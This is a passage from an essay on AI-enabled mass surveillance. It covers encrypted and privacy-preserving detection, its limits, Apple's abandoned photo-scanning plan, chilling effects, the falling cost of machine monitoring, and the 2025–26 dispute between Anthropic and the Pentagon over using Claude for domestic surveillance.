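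Parts of this are already in use. Danish farmers held a sugar-beet auction in 2008 in which over a thousand bidders kept their bids secret even from the auctioneer. SecureDNA uses related methods to screen DNA orders without seeing customers' sequences or showing customers its list of dangerous ones. Bigger programs are harder to run this way. Garfinkel's report found that secure multiparty computation made training a neural network about a thousand times slower, and that computing on fully encrypted data added far more overhead. NYU's *Encryption breakthrough lays groundwork for privacy-preserving AI models* describes a system that finds objects in encrypted images with a model of 139 million parameters. Reflection AI's Beam has about 3,600 times as many. These methods are practical today for matching phone numbers or DNA sequences in secret, but not for having a leading model judge everyone's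 encrypted conversations.

### What encryption does not fix

Trask's proposal aims to invade the privacy only of criminals, which would require a detector that never flags an innocent person. Encryption protects the people the software clears, but a human has to open the file of everyone the software flags, and nearly all of those people will be innocent, as with Bostrom's alarms. Privacy technology can reduce the number of innocent people exposed, from all of them to those wrongly flagged, but it cannot make the flags more accurate.

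A detector can also screen only the data it receives. A plotter can leave the phone at home or use one without the detector, so screening on devices works best against people who are not trying to hide.

Even narrow searches can reveal a lot when combined. If each yes-or-no answer halved the number of people who fit, 33 answers would be enough to pick out one person among 8 billion. An agency that could ask a thousand narrow questions about everybody would soon have a file on each person without reading their messages. Rules on monitoring therefore need to limit the number of searches as well as their content.

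The most serious weakness is that someone can change what the system searches for. Trask and colleagues call control over that choice "flow governance" and suggest dividing it among several parties, so that no one can alter the search alone. They admit that the method is morally neutral and that a perfectly private system can serve a bad purpose. Garfinkel adds that the method could expand surveillance, because governments would meet fewer privacy objections.

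Apple came close to building such a system. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to its cloud storage with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Apple would learn nothing about an account until about 30 photos had matched, and an employee would then check them. Critics replied that the phone could not identify what the fingerprints depicted, so a government could demand that Apple add fingerprints of protest photos. Apple promised to refuse such demands, but it dropped the plan in December 2022, and in 2023 it explained that decision with much the same argument its critics had made.

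Publishing the search list would reassure the public, but it would also tell attackers what to avoid. Trask's encrypted detector hides the list from criminals, but also from the public. An independent body could inspect the list in secret and publish a digital fingerprint of the approved version, so that people could detect later changes. People would still have to trust that body. That seems reasonable for a list of dangerous DNA sequences, which biologists can check, but much less so for a list of suspicious opinions.

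### Knowing that somebody might be watching

Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison he designed in the late eighteenth century, had one inspector in a central tower. The prisoners could not see him, so they had to behave as if he was always looking. Critics of total surveillance think even an honest, encrypted system would have the same effect. Most people cannot check a cryptographic proof, and one rumour of abuse could outweigh many audits. After the Snowden revelations, some people stopped reading about terrorism on Wikipedia, though they had not been accused of anything.

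Defenders of narrow monitoring can point out that people tolerate a great deal of machine inspection. Email companies scan every message for spam and viruses, and hardly anyone writes differently because of it. Sniffer dogs at airports don't change which books travellers pack. The effect on behaviour seems to depend on whether a match could get someone into trouble for what they think or say.

This reply works well for tests that look for a physical thing, such as explosives or the DNA of a virus, because a lawful opinion can't trigger them. It works poorly for software that searches conversations for signs of bad intent, because angry, morbid or curious people say many of the same things as dangerous ones, and they know it. Encryption would not help them, since they fear what the software will conclude about them, not that someone will read their messages. So if governments must monitor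 people, what they search for matters at least as much as how many people they search. A narrow test applied to every DNA order could leave people freer than a vague one applied to a thousand suspects' private conversations.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

High costs used to protect people from total monitoring. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for some 16 million people, or one for every 180. At that rate the United States would need 1.9 million. AI removes most of this expense. People speak about 16,000 words a day, or about 7.6 million tokens a year, and in 2025 some small models could read a million tokens for around ten US cents. Reading everything an American said would therefore cost about 76 cents a year, or US$260 million for the whole country. Recording and transcribing speech would cost more, but text messages need neither.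 The US$140 per person that Bostrom supposes looks generous for the reading alone.

Anthropic signed a US$200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but in 2026 the two fell out over how the military could use its AI model, Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to be able to use it for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

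Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate it a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled against one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority thought the department had enough grounds to see Claude's continued use in its systems as a national-security risk. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

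None of this proves that the Pentagon planned to spy on Americans. It said that it had no interest in doing so and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. But American agencies can lawfully buy location histories and other personal data in bulk from commercial brokers without a warrant. The Innovator's *How AI Is Fueling The Age Of Mass Surveillance* notes that a bill to stop this passed the House of Representatives in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. Before AI, an agency with records on 300 million people could study only a few of them closely. AI models can read such records at low cost, so an agency can now turn the same lawful purchase into a file on every citizen.

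Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in a January essay that powerful AI could find everyone who disagrees with a government and impose "a true panopticon on a scale that we don't see today". His company has an interest in appearing principled, but the calculation above suggests he is right about the cost. In a CBS interview on the day of the designation, he also argued that Congress should set the limits instead of leaving them to a contract negotiation.

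Events support him on that point. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. It said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance, and added more explicit wording after public criticism. Those terms bind only one supplier, and only while both sides keep the contract. An agency that disliked the terms could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no company could see what it was doing.
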